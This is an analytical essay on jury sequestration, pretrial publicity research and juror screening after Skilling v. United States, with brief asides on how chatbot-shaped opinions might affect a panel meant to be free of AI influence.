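The best counterargument is that isolation can help strangers deliberate well together. Erik Rasmussen served on the federal jury that spent 57 days sequestered during the 1993 trial of the police officers who beat Rodney King. He resented some of the restrictions, such as seeing his wife for an hour on Sundays while a marshal watched, but said sequestration had helped the deliberations and taught him to work through difficult issues with strangers. Another juror in the trial called sequestration "a horrendous experience".

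These two jurors' accounts are compatible, because closeness can have both effects. People who trust one another may find it easier to admit confusion or change their minds. They may also form cliques, or keep quiet to avoid upsetting someone they will see again outside the jury room. Walters recalled that everybody on the Denny jury loved everybody during the trial, when they could not discuss the case, but that she wanted to kill some of them once deliberations started.

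The evidence on bonding is no better than the evidence on rushing, since both rest on what a few jurors and observers said. But bonding has a further drawback for a panel used for comparison, because if twelve people have lived together for months and picked up one another's reactions, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to twelve. Several smaller panels that never meet one another would be more informative, and each could sit for less time.

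### What judges do instead

The National Center for State Courts later advised judges, in guidance that Welty quotes, to sequester juries only in the most serious cases and for the shortest possible time. Many judges now settle for partial sequestration. In the 2021 trial of Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who murdered George Floyd, jurors were under close supervision during the court day and went home in the evenings. Before closing arguments, the judge told them to pack their bags. They then stayed together until they found Chauvin guilty on all three charges, which took about ten hours.

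Sequestering jurors only during deliberations is more or less New York's old rule, except that a judge chose it for one trial. It protects jurors while they are arguing about the verdict, when an outsider's remark could tip a close vote, and it lets most of them look after their families. But the jurors sleep at home for weeks before deliberations begin, and sequestering them at that point doesn't undo the influence of anything they have already read.

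Judges still use partial sequestration in the most serious cases. WKBW's *Tops mass shooting trial jurors to be partially sequestered, judge orders* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge ordered it for the whole trial of Payton Gendron, who killed ten Black people at a Tops supermarket in Buffalo in 2022. The jury will decide whether he receives the death penalty. Judges generally isolate jurors to keep prejudicial news from them or to keep them safe, and both reasons could apply in a case like this.

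The court had already spent weeks on jurors' prior exposure to the case. When jury selection began on October 13, questions about the death penalty and about what people had heard of the case took up much of the day (Ja'ciel, *Death penalty, pretrial exposure dominate first day of Gendron jury selection*, 2026). By November 25, the day before Thanksgiving, the court had sworn in twelve jurors and six alternates and set opening statements for December 7 (WHAM 1180, *Jury Seated in Buffalo Supermarket Shooter's Federal Trial*, 2026). Supervision during the court day could not cover the break before opening statements. The jurors presumably spent the holiday with relatives who knew about the shooting and had opinions on the death penalty.

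Other judges refuse to isolate jurors. In 2025, lawyers for Victor Martinez-Hernandez, who was charged with the rape and murder of Rachel Morin in Maryland, asked for the jury to spend every night of the trial in a hotel without electronic devices. They cited pretrial publicity and growing national interest in the case. According to Hubbard's *Rachel Morin case*, Judge Yolanda Curtin called the request "extreme" and unnecessary, and said that no Maryland jury had been sequestered in more than 20 years. She also rejected an extra questionnaire about what potential jurors knew and whom they had given money to, because she thought the existing questioning was enough.

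The questionnaire was arguably the more useful of the two requests, because the defence was also worried about what people in Harford County had been reading since 2023. The defence had already asked for a change of venue in January.

Strict isolation works smoothly in at least one setting, the papal conclave. In May 2025, the Vatican blocked mobile signals and 133 cardinals gave up their phones until they elected Leo XIV on the second day. Their confinement was far easier to bear than the Simpson jury's because it was so short and because they could start on their single task at once, while the Simpson jurors had to hear months of evidence before they could discuss it. The cardinals had also accepted an office that carries this duty, whereas jurors are summoned. They had no young children at home and no employer waiting for them, and a panel made up only of such people would do a poor job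 of representing the public. The Vatican also made no attempt to undo prior exposure. The cardinals had spent the days before the conclave discussing the Church's future with one another, and they had been free to read press coverage of the candidates.

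## Two meta-analyses of how pretrial publicity shifts verdicts

The Simpson jurors had already followed months of coverage, and how much that matters depends on how far such exposure still shifts people's conclusions after they have heard the evidence. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1960s, with results ranging from a strong bias to none. Two meta-analyses found nearly the same average correlation, about .16, between seeing publicity against a defendant and judging that defendant guilty. A few researchers think even this modest figure overstates the effect in real courtrooms.

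### What a correlation of .16 means

*The Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Juror Verdicts* (Steblay, Besirevic and colleagues, 1999) pooled 44 tests with 5,755 participants. Each test compared people who had seen negative publicity about a defendant with people who had seen less of it or none. The average correlation between exposure and verdict was .16.

The correlation, written r, measures how closely seeing the publicity goes together with voting guilty among mock jurors, on a scale from −1 to 1. If r were 0, exposed and unexposed jurors would convict equally often, and if it were 1, every exposed juror would convict and every unexposed juror would acquit.

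An r of .16 means that publicity accounts for under 3% of the variation in verdicts (r squared), but conviction rates give a better idea of the effect's size. If half of the jurors see the publicity and half of all jurors convict, the gap between the two groups' conviction rates equals r, so 58% of exposed jurors convict and 42% of unexposed jurors do. On a jury of twelve, that is about seven votes to convict instead of five.

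The conversion assumes that half of all jurors convict. With two groups of equal size and an overall conviction rate of p, the gap is 2r√(p(1−p)), which shrinks as p moves away from one half. If 80% of jurors convict, an r of .16 means conviction rates of about 86% and 74%. Many experiments also ask jurors to rate the defendant's guilt on a numerical scale instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. If those ratings follow a bell curve and jurors in the upper half would convict, the same r means a slightly smaller gap than the original conversion gives, about 56% against 44%.

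*Personal Beliefs and Public Print* (Locatelli, 2011) reports a larger meta-analysis of 99 studies, which Locatelli carried out with Kluwe and with Fulero, who had also worked on the first one. They separated judgments made before the trial from those made after it. The average correlation was .32 before the trial (from 37 results) and .16 after it (from 68). The trial evidence therefore seems to remove about half of the bias, though some of the drop may arise because the two averages come from partly different studies.

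The table converts these figures into conviction rates, again assuming that half of all jurors convict.

| Publicity against the defendant | r | Exposed jurors who convict | Unexposed jurors who convict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before the trial | .32 | 66% | 34% |
| Average after the trial | .16 | 58% | 42% |
| Low end of the range for a single study, after the trial | −.22 | 39% | 61% |
| High end of the range for a single study, after the trial | .55 | 78% | 22% |

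The average after the trial is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from .12 to .21, so it is very unlikely that the average effect is zero. The last two rows show where one more study of this kind might land. Locatelli and her co-authors assumed that the true effect differs between settings, and their range includes strong bias, no bias and bias in the opposite direction. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one study in five should find no bias or a reversed one.

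Publicity can also favour the defendant. Locatelli describes a survey in which people who had seen more of O. J. Simpson in the media were more likely to think him innocent, apparently because they felt they knew him. She also reports that Greene and Loftus found a similar effect by accident in 1984, when conviction rates suddenly fell in their research on eyewitness testimony. Many participants said they had acquitted because of a recent news story about an unrelated case, in which a victim had identified the wrong man. Removing people who had heard of the case being judged would miss this kind of influence, as would asking panellists whether they had discussed the panel's question with a chatbot.

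The later meta-analysis presumably includes most of the studies in the earlier one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent analyses would be. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, pooled 98 effects and found that publicity against defendants made people more likely to think them guilty, while publicity in their favour made people less likely to. The size of the effect varied with several factors, including whether a study measured individual jurors or whole juries and whether it was published.

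The difference between published and unpublished results is a reason for caution. Journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect, so an average based mostly on published work may be too high. Locatelli and her co-authors asked other researchers for unpublished studies, which reduces this problem but can't remove it, because researchers don't keep records of every failed experiment. Devine, who supervised the Purdue thesis, later worked with Hoetger, Brank, Drew and Rees on a separate meta-analysis, *The Impact of Pretrial Publicity on Mock Juror and Jury Verdicts* (2022).

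### Which studies find more bias

In the experiments that Locatelli pooled, publicity had the most effect when the trial evidence was moderately strong. This fits the liberation hypothesis, proposed in the 1960s, which holds that jurors follow the evidence when it clearly favours one side and draw on other things when it doesn't. In one study she describes, Freedman and Burke asked people about a real case that had not yet come to trial. Those who knew more about the case were more likely to think the defendant guilty, but the difference disappeared once everyone had read an invented trial summary. The evidence in that summary was so weak that only about 31% of participants convicted.

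Several researchers have deliberately picked moderately strong cases, because publicity is more likely to make a difference in them. This is sensible for finding out how publicity works, but it raises the average effect. It also makes the research more relevant to an AI-free panel, which would probably be asked about questions where the arguments are fairly evenly balanced.

Pretrial publicity can have a large effect in a close civil case. In one experiment, reported in *Pretrial Publicity and Civil Cases*, Bornstein, Whisenhunt and colleagues (2002) had 72 students read an article and then a one-page summary of a fictional lawsuit by a woman with ovarian cancer against a chemical company over polluted water. The article was neutral, made the company look bad, or made the woman look bad. Of the students who read the neutral article, 46% found the company liable, compared with 75% of those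 who read the article against the company and 25% of those who read the article against the woman.

The difference between 75% and 46% amounts to a correlation of about .30, nearly twice the average in the meta-analyses. The design helps to explain the larger effect. Bornstein and colleagues tested thirty invented facts on other students and built the slanted articles from those that clearly swayed them, and the trial was only a page long. A civil case also requires less proof than a criminal one. The estimate is rough because each group had only 24 students, and the effect of the article against the woman fell just short of statistical significance. The articles also did not significantly change how much money the students awarded her.

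The two meta-analyses disagree about several conditions that make the bias larger. Steblay and colleagues found bigger effects among people from the jury pool than among students, while Locatelli found no difference. Steblay and colleagues also found bigger effects in sexual abuse cases, whereas Locatelli found smaller effects for sex offences. Both found bigger effects in murder cases.

One likely reason is that certain study features tend to occur together. A survey about a notorious local crime questions ordinary residents, relies on real publicity, often takes place months after the first headlines, and usually presents no trial evidence. If such surveys show a large effect, a meta-analysis will associate it with all of these features, even if the lack of trial evidence explains all of it. Steblay and colleagues did find larger effects for real publicity, for longer delays and in studies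 that asked for a verdict before the trial. Locatelli reduced this problem by analysing pretrial and post-trial results separately. Her finding that more realistic trial presentations produce smaller effects is therefore probably a better guide to real trials, and it suggests that .16 is somewhat too high for them.

The studies suggest why evidence weakens the bias without eliminating it. In Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough's *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, mock jurors read articles for or against a defendant, or unrelated ones, and watched a videotaped murder trial a week later. Both kinds of slanted article affected the verdicts. They also affected how jurors interpreted evidence before deciding, which psychologists call predecisional distortion. For example, a juror who already suspects the defendant may hear a hesitant alibi as a lie and then count it as fresh evidence of guilt.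 In another experiment that Locatelli describes, people who knew of a defendant's criminal record were more likely to see him as a "typical criminal", which led to more guilty verdicts.

### A real case followed as it happened

Judges have long complained that this research is artificial. In 1996 the judge in the Oklahoma City bombing case said he had more faith in his own experience than in research based largely on simulated trials, although he still moved the trial to Denver. In *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?*, Daftary-Kapur and Penrod (2014) tried to answer such complaints by following a real trial.

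The case concerned Sean Bell, whom police officers shot dead outside a nightclub in Queens, New York, the night before his wedding. The officers fired 50 shots at his car. Press coverage included support for both sides, and both complained about it in court. The researchers recruited one group in New York, where people had been hearing about the case for 14 months, and another in Boston, where only 5% had heard of it. About two weeks before the trial began, the Boston participants read five or ten articles that favoured either the prosecution or the defence. In six online sessions over ten weeks, both groups read testimony from the trial as it unfolded and rated the officers' guilt.

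*Examining Pretrial Publicity in a Shadow Jury Paradigm* (Daftary Kapur, Penrod and colleagues, 2014) studied 115 New Yorkers and 156 Bostonians. In Boston, 62.8% of those who had read articles favouring the prosecution convicted the officers on trial on at least one count, compared with 40% of those who had read articles favouring the defence. In New York, the figures were 72.4% and 40.6%. The bias appeared after the opening statements and persisted through the closing arguments and the judge's instructions. Participants who had seen more coverage were more biased.

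These gaps of 23 and 32 points are between two opposite slants, while the meta-analytic average of 16 is between one slant and little or no publicity. If both slants had equal force, each would account for half of the gap, or 11 to 16 points, which is roughly consistent with the meta-analyses.

The Boston result is stronger evidence that publicity caused the difference, because the researchers chose what people read. In New York, the researchers grouped people by which side they were biased towards, and people who already distrusted the police may have sought out articles critical of them. So some of the 32-point gap could reflect opinions people held before Bell was shot.

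Daftary-Kapur and Penrod conclude that laboratory findings carry over to real life, because the bias in the two cities did not differ significantly. But the groups were too small to show that the effects were equal. Even if each group had split evenly between the two slants, the margin of error on the difference between the cities would be more than 20 points. The samples also differed in racial makeup, which could matter in a case about police officers who killed a Black man. About 86% of the Boston sample was white, compared with 57% in New York.

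The study's evidence on remedies is weaker still. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod suggest that a continuance may not help, because the bias in New York lasted 14 months. But New Yorkers could read about the case throughout that time, so the study did not test what happens when coverage stops. Everyone also received the standard instruction to avoid the news, so there was no uninstructed group for comparison.

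The study does establish that a few newspaper articles can still influence people after weeks of real testimony. That answers a common objection to laboratory work, that a bias measured an hour after reading an article might be gone by the next day. However, the participants did not decide a real defendant's fate. The officers had chosen to be tried by a judge without a jury, and he acquitted them all.

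### The case that the effect is overstated

Jon Bruschke, a communication scholar at California State University, Fullerton, is the best-known critic of the idea that publicity has a strong effect. Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity* sets out his reasons. He argues that people forget what they read, citing a study in which participants read three front-page stories that named a drug dealer 17 times, and only one of them could recall the name two weeks later. He also argues that trials make jurors concentrate on the evidence, which should outweigh vaguer impressions from the news. He adds that real defendants often wait six months to two years for trial, while experiments allow a few weeks at most. He considers each shortcut in the experiments tolerable by itself, but thinks they all inflate the estimated effect.

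The argument that jurors forget publicity is weak, because a juror can forget the defendant's name and still remember that he was a drug dealer, and the court will supply the name anyway. The argument that jurors concentrate on the evidence is better, since Locatelli found that the bias was about half as large after the trial as before it. But if evidence outweighed publicity completely, the bias after the trial would be close to zero.

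Other critics have suggested that the experiments create the bias they measure. In 1998, Freedman, Martin and Mota found that publicity raised ratings of guilt after the trial only among people they had asked for an opinion beforehand, perhaps because those people felt committed to it. Locatelli checked this across the 68 post-trial results and found that asking for an early opinion made no difference on average.

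Bruschke's own experiments have produced mixed results. In one from 2016, favourable publicity had an effect and negative publicity did not, though jurors who had seen negative coverage still convicted more often than those who had seen positive coverage. He has pointed out that across the literature, studies that find an effect are about as common as studies that find none and studies with mixed results. A real effect of modest size would produce roughly this pattern, so pooling the results is more informative than counting the studies that found an effect. The average test in the first meta-analysis had about 130 participants. If the true correlation is .16, a test of that size will reach statistical significance a little less than half the time.

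His most important evidence comes from real courts. *Relationship between pretrial publicity and trial outcomes* (Bruschke and Loges, 1999) compared the verdicts in federal murder trials with the number of news stories about each case. William Loges gave the figures, which cover about 300 trials between 1993 and 1995, in an interview with WNYC Studios. Courts convicted 79% of defendants whose cases had no coverage, 92% of those with one to five stories, 68% of those with five to ten, and 81% of those with 11 or more. The most heavily covered cases therefore had almost the same conviction rate as those with no coverage. Bruschke and Loges's later study of federal murder and bank robbery cases in three cities gave similar results.

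Bruschke told Cal State Fullerton that much of the earlier research had never been linked to trial outcomes. That is a fair complaint, since defendants care about real verdicts and it would be strange to ignore them just because experiments are tidier.

### What the court records can rule out

The court figures are less precise than they appear. Loges said that 70% of the cases had no coverage, but Locatelli puts it at 46%. If Loges is right and the remaining cases were spread evenly, only about 30 trials had heavy coverage. The two-point gap between those trials and the ones without coverage then has a margin of error of about 15 points. At a conviction rate of 80%, the average from the meta-analyses implies a gap of about 13 points. The records are therefore consistent with both that gap and no effect. With Locatelli's figure, they would still be barely consistent with a 13-point gap.

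Bruschke and Loges also counted stories without recording which side they favoured, as Locatelli points out. Most crime coverage favours the prosecution, but some doesn't, and they counted both kinds alike. Heavily covered cases probably also differ from others in many ways, such as how much money each side spends. Sentences tended to be longer in cases with more coverage, which Loges told Oregon State University might be due to the nature of the crime. Cases that attract reporters might also have stronger or weaker evidence than the rest, which could hide or imitate an effect of publicity on verdicts. Guilty pleas add to the uncertainty, because most defendants never reach a trial and those with the worst evidence against them have good reason to plead.

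Another study of real trials, published by Devine and colleagues in 2009 and summarised by Locatelli, did find a connection between publicity and verdicts. The researchers sent questionnaires to judges, lawyers and jurors in Indiana. The judges reported whether a case had received significant publicity or whether they had removed jurors because of it. Publicity was still related to the verdict after the researchers allowed for the strength of the evidence. When they divided the cases into three groups by strength of evidence, publicity mattered only in the moderate group. This matches the experiments, but it relies on judges' impressions of both the publicity and the evidence, and a judge who remembers a sensational trial may not rate either accurately.

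Both sides could be largely right, because they are measuring different things. Most of the experiments measure how one-sided publicity affects an individual in a fairly close case, with at most one or two of the court's remedies in place. The court records show what effect remains after lawyers have questioned prospective jurors, the judge has instructed the jury, the parties have argued their case for days, and the twelve jurors have deliberated. Bruschke and Loges have suggested that remedies that fail individually might work in combination, but hardly any experiments have tested this. Deliberation could also make the bias worse, since it can pass the bias on to jurors who never saw the publicity, according to Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*.

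We can learn little about the most notorious cases from either kind of evidence. The most heavily covered case in the records that Bruschke and Loges collected had 141 articles, while researchers studying the Oklahoma City bombing analysed a random sample of more than 1,500. Experiments rarely give participants more than a handful. More articles produced more bias in the Bell case, which suggests that heavy coverage is worse, but nobody knows whether 1,000 articles are much worse than ten.

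Publicity against a defendant almost certainly biases mock jurors on average, probably by ten to twenty percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. The effect on real jurors is likely to be near the lower end of that range or below it, because of publication bias and because more realistic studies find smaller effects. An effect of that size could still change the outcome of a close vote, though the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

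It is also an average over experiments in which the publicity had one clear direction. Researchers wrote or chose articles that made a defendant look guilty, then counted how many more people convicted. If half of the jurors had instead read articles for the prosecution and half for the defence, the total number of convictions might hardly have changed, even though many individuals would have voted differently. Information shaped by AI could resemble either situation. If the main chatbots all lean the same way on a question, as the similar results for the six models in DeliberationBench may indicate, a panel's conclusions could shift as a mock jury's do. If they mostly reinforce what each user already thinks, the panel's average might stay the same while its members become harder to persuade. A correlation between exposure and verdicts would barely detect this second kind of influence.

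## Skilling v. United States and the screening of jurors by questioning

Publicity shifts verdicts, at least among mock jurors, so an obvious remedy is to ask prospective jurors what they have heard and dismiss those it has biased. The leading modern ruling on how much questioning is enough is *Skilling v. United States* (2010). The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a jury that a judge had picked in five hours, in a city where the defendant's company had eliminated thousands of jobs. Research on jurors suggests that the Court trusted such questioning too much, mainly because people are poor judges of their own bias.

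### Choosing a jury in Houston

Jeffrey Skilling was chief executive of Enron, a Houston energy company, for six months in 2001. Less than four months after he resigned, the company went bankrupt, and thousands of employees lost their jobs and retirement savings. Over the next three years the Houston Chronicle mentioned Enron in more than 4,000 articles. Local television stations aired about 19,000 segments on the company, and more than 1,600 of them named Skilling. In 2004 a grand jury indicted Skilling, Enron's founder, Kenneth Lay, and its former chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, for conspiracy and fraud.

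Skilling asked the court to move the trial. The judge refused because he thought the coverage had mostly been objective and that questioning would expose any bias. He mailed 400 prospective jurors a 14-page questionnaire with 77 questions, which Skilling's lawyers had largely written. It asked where people got their news, what they remembered about Enron and whether they had an opinion of the defendants. The judge excused about 90 people for hardship. The two sides then agreed to drop another 119, including everyone who said their opinions would stop them from being impartial.

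Three weeks before the trial was due to start, Causey pleaded guilty. The judge postponed the trial by two weeks but again refused to move it to another location. On January 30, 2006, about 160 prospective jurors came to a courthouse six blocks from Enron's old headquarters. When the judge asked the group whether anyone doubted their ability to be fair, two raised their hands. One of them had written on his questionnaire that none of his opinions would keep him from being impartial. He now told the judge that he "would dearly love to sit on this jury" and help put the defendants away for life.

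The judge dismissed both men and called the others to the bench one at a time, usually for less than five minutes each. By the end of the day he had twelve jurors and four alternates. After a four-month trial, the jury convicted Skilling on 19 counts and acquitted him on nine.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

Skilling argued that the judge should have presumed the community was too prejudiced for a fair trial and moved the case. He also argued that the jury was in fact biased. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments, though three of the nine justices dissented on the second. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts presume prejudice only in extreme cases. She contrasted Skilling's case with *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963), in which a television station had broadcast a prisoner's filmed confession to murder three times in a parish of 150,000 people. Houston had 4.5 million potential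 jurors, the news stories about Skilling contained no confession, and more than four years had passed between the bankruptcy and the trial. Ginsburg gave particular weight to the nine acquittals, which she thought a prejudiced jury would have been unlikely to deliver.

The acquittals are weaker evidence than she suggested. They rule out a jury determined to convict Skilling of everything, but publicity could still have made jurors somewhat more likely to convict, as it does in the experiments, while leaving them willing to acquit where the evidence was thin. All nine acquittals were on insider trading charges, so the jury may have found the evidence for those charges less convincing.

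Ginsburg assessed actual bias using the questionnaires, the individual interviews and the judge's in-person impression of the prospective jurors. Of the 16 jurors and alternates, 14 said they had paid little attention to news about Enron, and none had ticked the box for having an opinion of Skilling. His lawyers had also declined to ask follow-up questions of more than half the people interviewed. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result on the simpler ground that a defendant whose jurors are impartial has received what the Constitution requires, however hostile the city.

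Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, agreed that the judge could keep the trial in Houston, though she called the question close. But she thought the questioning of jurors was far too brief given the anger in the city. She counted 188 of 283 questionnaires that suggested a leaning towards conviction, and only 15 that raised no concern.

She also showed how the judge had handled doubtful answers. Juror 29 had lost at least $50,000 in retirement savings and had written that Skilling was "not an honest man". After she promised to presume innocence, the judge agreed with the prosecution that "we have to take her at her word" and refused to remove her for bias. Juror 63, who did serve, had written that Skilling and Lay "probably knew they were breaking the law". The judge accepted her assurance after about four minutes of questions. Juror 63 was among those who had not ticked the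 box for having an opinion of Skilling, so the box was evidently a poor measure of jurors' opinions.

Sotomayor's count probably measures something different from a survey Skilling commissioned, which seems to conflict with it. The survey found that about two in three potential jurors in the Houston area had never heard of Skilling or had no opinion of him, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Pretrial publicity’s limited effect on the right to a fair trial*. Sotomayor counted hostile views about Enron or any of the defendants, and someone could be furious with Enron's executives without knowing Skilling's name.

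### Impartial, not ignorant

The rule that the Court applied to Skilling's jurors goes back at least to 1807, when Chief Justice John Marshall presided over the treason trial of Aaron Burr, a former vice president, after months of detailed newspaper coverage in Virginia. Curtner and Kassier (2005), in *Not in Our Town*, report that Marshall examined 48 people on the first day and excused 44 who admitted that the newspapers had influenced them. Marshall wrote that a prejudiced man may declare that he will follow the evidence, "but the law will not trust him". He would accept jurors with a "light impression" of the case, but he did not let them decide for themselves how light it was.

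The Supreme Court kept some of this distrust in *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961). Newspapers that reached 95% of homes in a rural Indiana county had reported Leslie Irvin's confession to six murders, and eight of his twelve jurors thought he was guilty before they heard any evidence. All twelve promised to be fair, but the Court gave their promises little weight and overturned the conviction. The same decision set out the rule that jurors need not be ignorant of a case if they can set their opinions aside.

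Five years later, in *Sheppard v. Maxwell*, the Court again overturned a conviction despite the jurors' assurances, though mainly because the judge had failed to control the press during the trial. In *Patton v. Yount* (1984), 77% of the prospective jurors questioned said they would carry an opinion into the jury box. The Court let the conviction stand because four years had passed since the first trial and the judge had spent ten days questioning them.

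*Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991) concerned a prisoner who had murdered a woman while on a work detail. Eight of the twelve jurors had read or heard something about the case. The judge asked people in groups of four whether they could be fair but refused to ask what they had read, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that he did not have to. A dissent objected that a judge can't realistically assess a juror's impartiality without knowing what the juror has seen.

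An appeals court threw out the Boston Marathon bomber's death sentence because the trial judge had not asked each potential juror what they had seen or heard about the case. In *United States v. Tsarnaev* (2022), the Supreme Court restored the sentence by six votes to three. It pointed to the rest of the screening, which began with a 100-question form for 1,373 people and continued with three weeks of individual questioning. Kistler (2024) proposes that the Constitution should require such questions about content when the publicity is extensive and prejudicial enough.

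These rulings set a legal minimum, and appeals courts defer heavily to the trial judge, who saw the jurors in person. The Supreme Court can hold that questioning was adequate without finding that it caught the biased people, so the experiments are a better guide to how well questioning detects bias.

### Whether people can judge their own impartiality

Judges still depend a good deal on what jurors say about themselves. Under Florida law, for example, having an opinion about a case does not disqualify a juror who declares that they can reach an impartial verdict, provided the court agrees. Such a declaration is useful only if jurors know how much their opinions will affect their judgment.

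In *The Prejudicial Impact of Pretrial Publicity* (1991), Gary Moran and Brian Cutler tested this by surveying potential jurors in two real cases, about 600 in a drug-trafficking case and 100 in a case about the killing of a police officer. People who knew more about a case were more likely to think the defendant guilty. But they were no less likely to say that they could be impartial, so a judge who relied on that answer would have kept the best-informed and most hostile people.

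Nobody in the surveys heard a trial, so a person who thought a defendant guilty might still put that opinion aside in court, as the legal rule supposes. An older study by Sue, Smith and Pedroza (1975) did ask for verdicts. *Pretrial Publicity, Voir Dire, and Challenges for Cause* (2013), an article for trial consultants in *The Jury Expert*, reports that participants in that study who had seen damaging publicity and said they could be fair were still more likely to convict than those who had not seen it. The article also reports that Robertson and colleagues found much the same in civil cases.

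Some jurors presumably lie, because they want a seat at a famous trial or are embarrassed to admit a prejudice in public. Curtner and Kassier also mention nerves, which have made some people forget their own names in court. Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. Psychologists have found that people often cannot report what influenced a judgment, even when warned of the likely influence, and that they notice biases in others more readily than in themselves. Curtner and Kassier quote a judge who compared asking jurors whether they can be fair to asking a practising alcoholic whether his drinking is under control.

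People are probably better at reporting what they have been exposed to than how it affected them. Most could say whether they followed the Enron story. Robertson and colleagues propose dismissing anyone whose impartiality a court could reasonably question, whatever that person says. The Jury Expert objects that in a notorious case this would leave only people with no interest in the news. The objection matters less in ordinary trials. Jon Bruschke, a critic of publicity research, told the Reporters Committee that only eight or nine cases a year become a national media sensation, and that in the rest it is easy to find twelve people who have not been paying attention.

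The organisers of an AI-free panel could ask people how often they use chatbots and get fairly usable answers, but few people could say which of their opinions came from an AI-written article or from a friend who had consulted a chatbot.

### Whether longer questioning works better

*A Test of Voir Dire as a Remedy for the Prejudicial Effects of Pretrial Publicity* (Dexter, Cutler and Moran, 1992) tested whether questioning jurors more extensively counters the effects of publicity. Some mock jurors were exposed to damaging publicity and others to none. They then received either minimal or extended questioning before watching a trial. Extended questioning made jurors less inclined to blame the defendant in general, but it did not significantly narrow the gap between those who had seen the publicity and those who had not. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

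That experiment mainly tested whether questioning helps people correct their own bias. Questioning also gives judges and lawyers information for deciding whom to remove. The Jury Expert cites an experiment by Kerr and colleagues in which judges and lawyers did not rely only on jurors' descriptions of themselves and still failed to choose a more impartial jury.

Salerno, Campbell and colleagues found more encouraging results in a much larger study of civil cases, *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation* (2021). They tested both the length of questioning and a practice that lawyers call rehabilitation. In rehabilitation, a judge explains to a juror who has admitted a bias why it is important to set it aside, then asks whether the juror can do so. In the Skilling case, Juror 29 similarly began her interview by admitting a bias and ended it by promising an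 open mind.

According to JD Supra's *Treat Truncated Voir Dire as Useless*, the researchers recruited 2,041 mock jurors and gave each juror one of three real cases, about a wrongful birth, a missed diagnosis or an insurer acting in bad faith. Before the trial, some jurors answered no questions, some answered a few generic ones, and some answered many about relevant attitudes and experiences. The researchers also varied whether jurors heard the rehabilitation message before saying whether they could be unbiased.

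The generic questions did little to identify which jurors would favour which side, but the detailed questions about attitudes did predict people's decisions. Rehabilitation did not stop those attitudes from affecting the outcome, so a judge who persuades a juror to promise fairness may not make that juror any fairer.

Salerno and colleagues studied general attitudes, such as views on lawsuits, rather than publicity about a particular case, so their result doesn't contradict Dexter, Cutler and Moran's. It suggests that asking people specific questions about what they think is more useful than asking whether they can be fair. Lawyers have decades of experience with questions that reveal attitudes to lawsuits, but anyone screening panellists for AI influence would first have to find out which answers predict anything.

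The Jury Expert recommends a different use of questioning, in which lawyers try to reduce bias by asking each juror to imagine other explanations for what the news reported. According to the article, these jurors should then decide much as unexposed jurors would, but it cites no test of the whole procedure. The method also has a drawback for a panel meant to provide an independent comparison, because if the organisers argue with people's opinions during the selection interview, the panel's conclusions will partly reflect the organisers' views.

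### How many biased people get through

Even fairly good questioning leaves many biased people in the pool. Suppose that 30% of a pool of 1,000 people are biased, and that questioning catches 60% of them without removing anyone else. It removes 180 of the 300 biased people and leaves 120, so about 15% of the remaining 820 people are biased.

If a share b of the pool is biased and questioning catches a share c of the biased people, the share still biased among those who pass is b(1 − c) / (1 − bc). The table applies this formula to several invented cases. The last column shows the chance that twelve people drawn at random from those who passed are all unbiased.

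| Biased share of the pool | Share of biased people caught | Biased share of those who pass | Chance of twelve unbiased jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 30% | 1% |
| 30% | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| 30% | 90% | 4% | 60% |
| 67% | 60% | 45% | Less than 1% |

In the main example, questioning halves the share of biased people but leaves an 85% chance of at least one biased juror. The judge would have to catch about 86% of the biased people to have an even chance of a jury with no biased jurors. If the judge in the main example also wrongly dismissed a fifth of the unbiased people, the biased share of those who passed would rise from 15% to about 18%.

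The last row uses roughly the share of people whose questionnaires worried Sotomayor. It is only an illustration, since a hostile remark about Enron does not prove that someone would be unable to judge Skilling fairly. The arithmetic also treats bias as something people either have or lack, though it comes in degrees. Questioning probably catches the most extreme people first, like the man who wanted to put the defendants away, so those who remain may be only mildly biased. But nobody knows whether real questioning catches anything like 60%, and the experiments by Dexter and Kerr give little reason to assume it does.

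Screening works worst when most of the pool should be excluded. If AI had shaped the relevant opinions of 90% of a population, and interviews screened out 60% of those people, 78% of the candidates who passed would still have AI-influenced opinions.

### Moving the trial

A change of venue replaces the whole jury pool, so it does not depend on jurors' insight into their own minds. It can greatly reduce exposure to publicity. In the Sean Bell study, Daftary-Kapur and Penrod found that 85% of their New York participants already knew of the case, compared with 5% in Boston.

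Less exposure to publicity does not always lead to different verdicts. Before the California murder trial of Richard Allen Davis, the psychologist Ebbe Ebbesen of UC San Diego described possible evidence to people over the telephone and asked for their judgments. People in Sonoma County knew much more about the case than people in San Diego, but both groups changed their opinions with the strength of the evidence in the same way. Ebbesen estimated that Davis would face a slightly greater risk of conviction in San Diego. A telephone summary is a poor substitute for a trial, but the result gives reason to doubt that the best-informed community is always the most biased.

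Judges seldom move trials, even when the defendant's life is at stake. Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it* summarises a study by Bakhshay and Haney, who found that coverage of death penalty cases tends to be highly negative and sensational. Alaska's supreme court ruled in 1980 that a defendant need not prove actual bias to get a trial moved, because questioning jurors is not "an infallible Geiger counter of juror prejudice". In the next 25 years, according to Curtner and Kassier, the state's court of appeals reversed only one conviction over a judge's refusal to move the trial.

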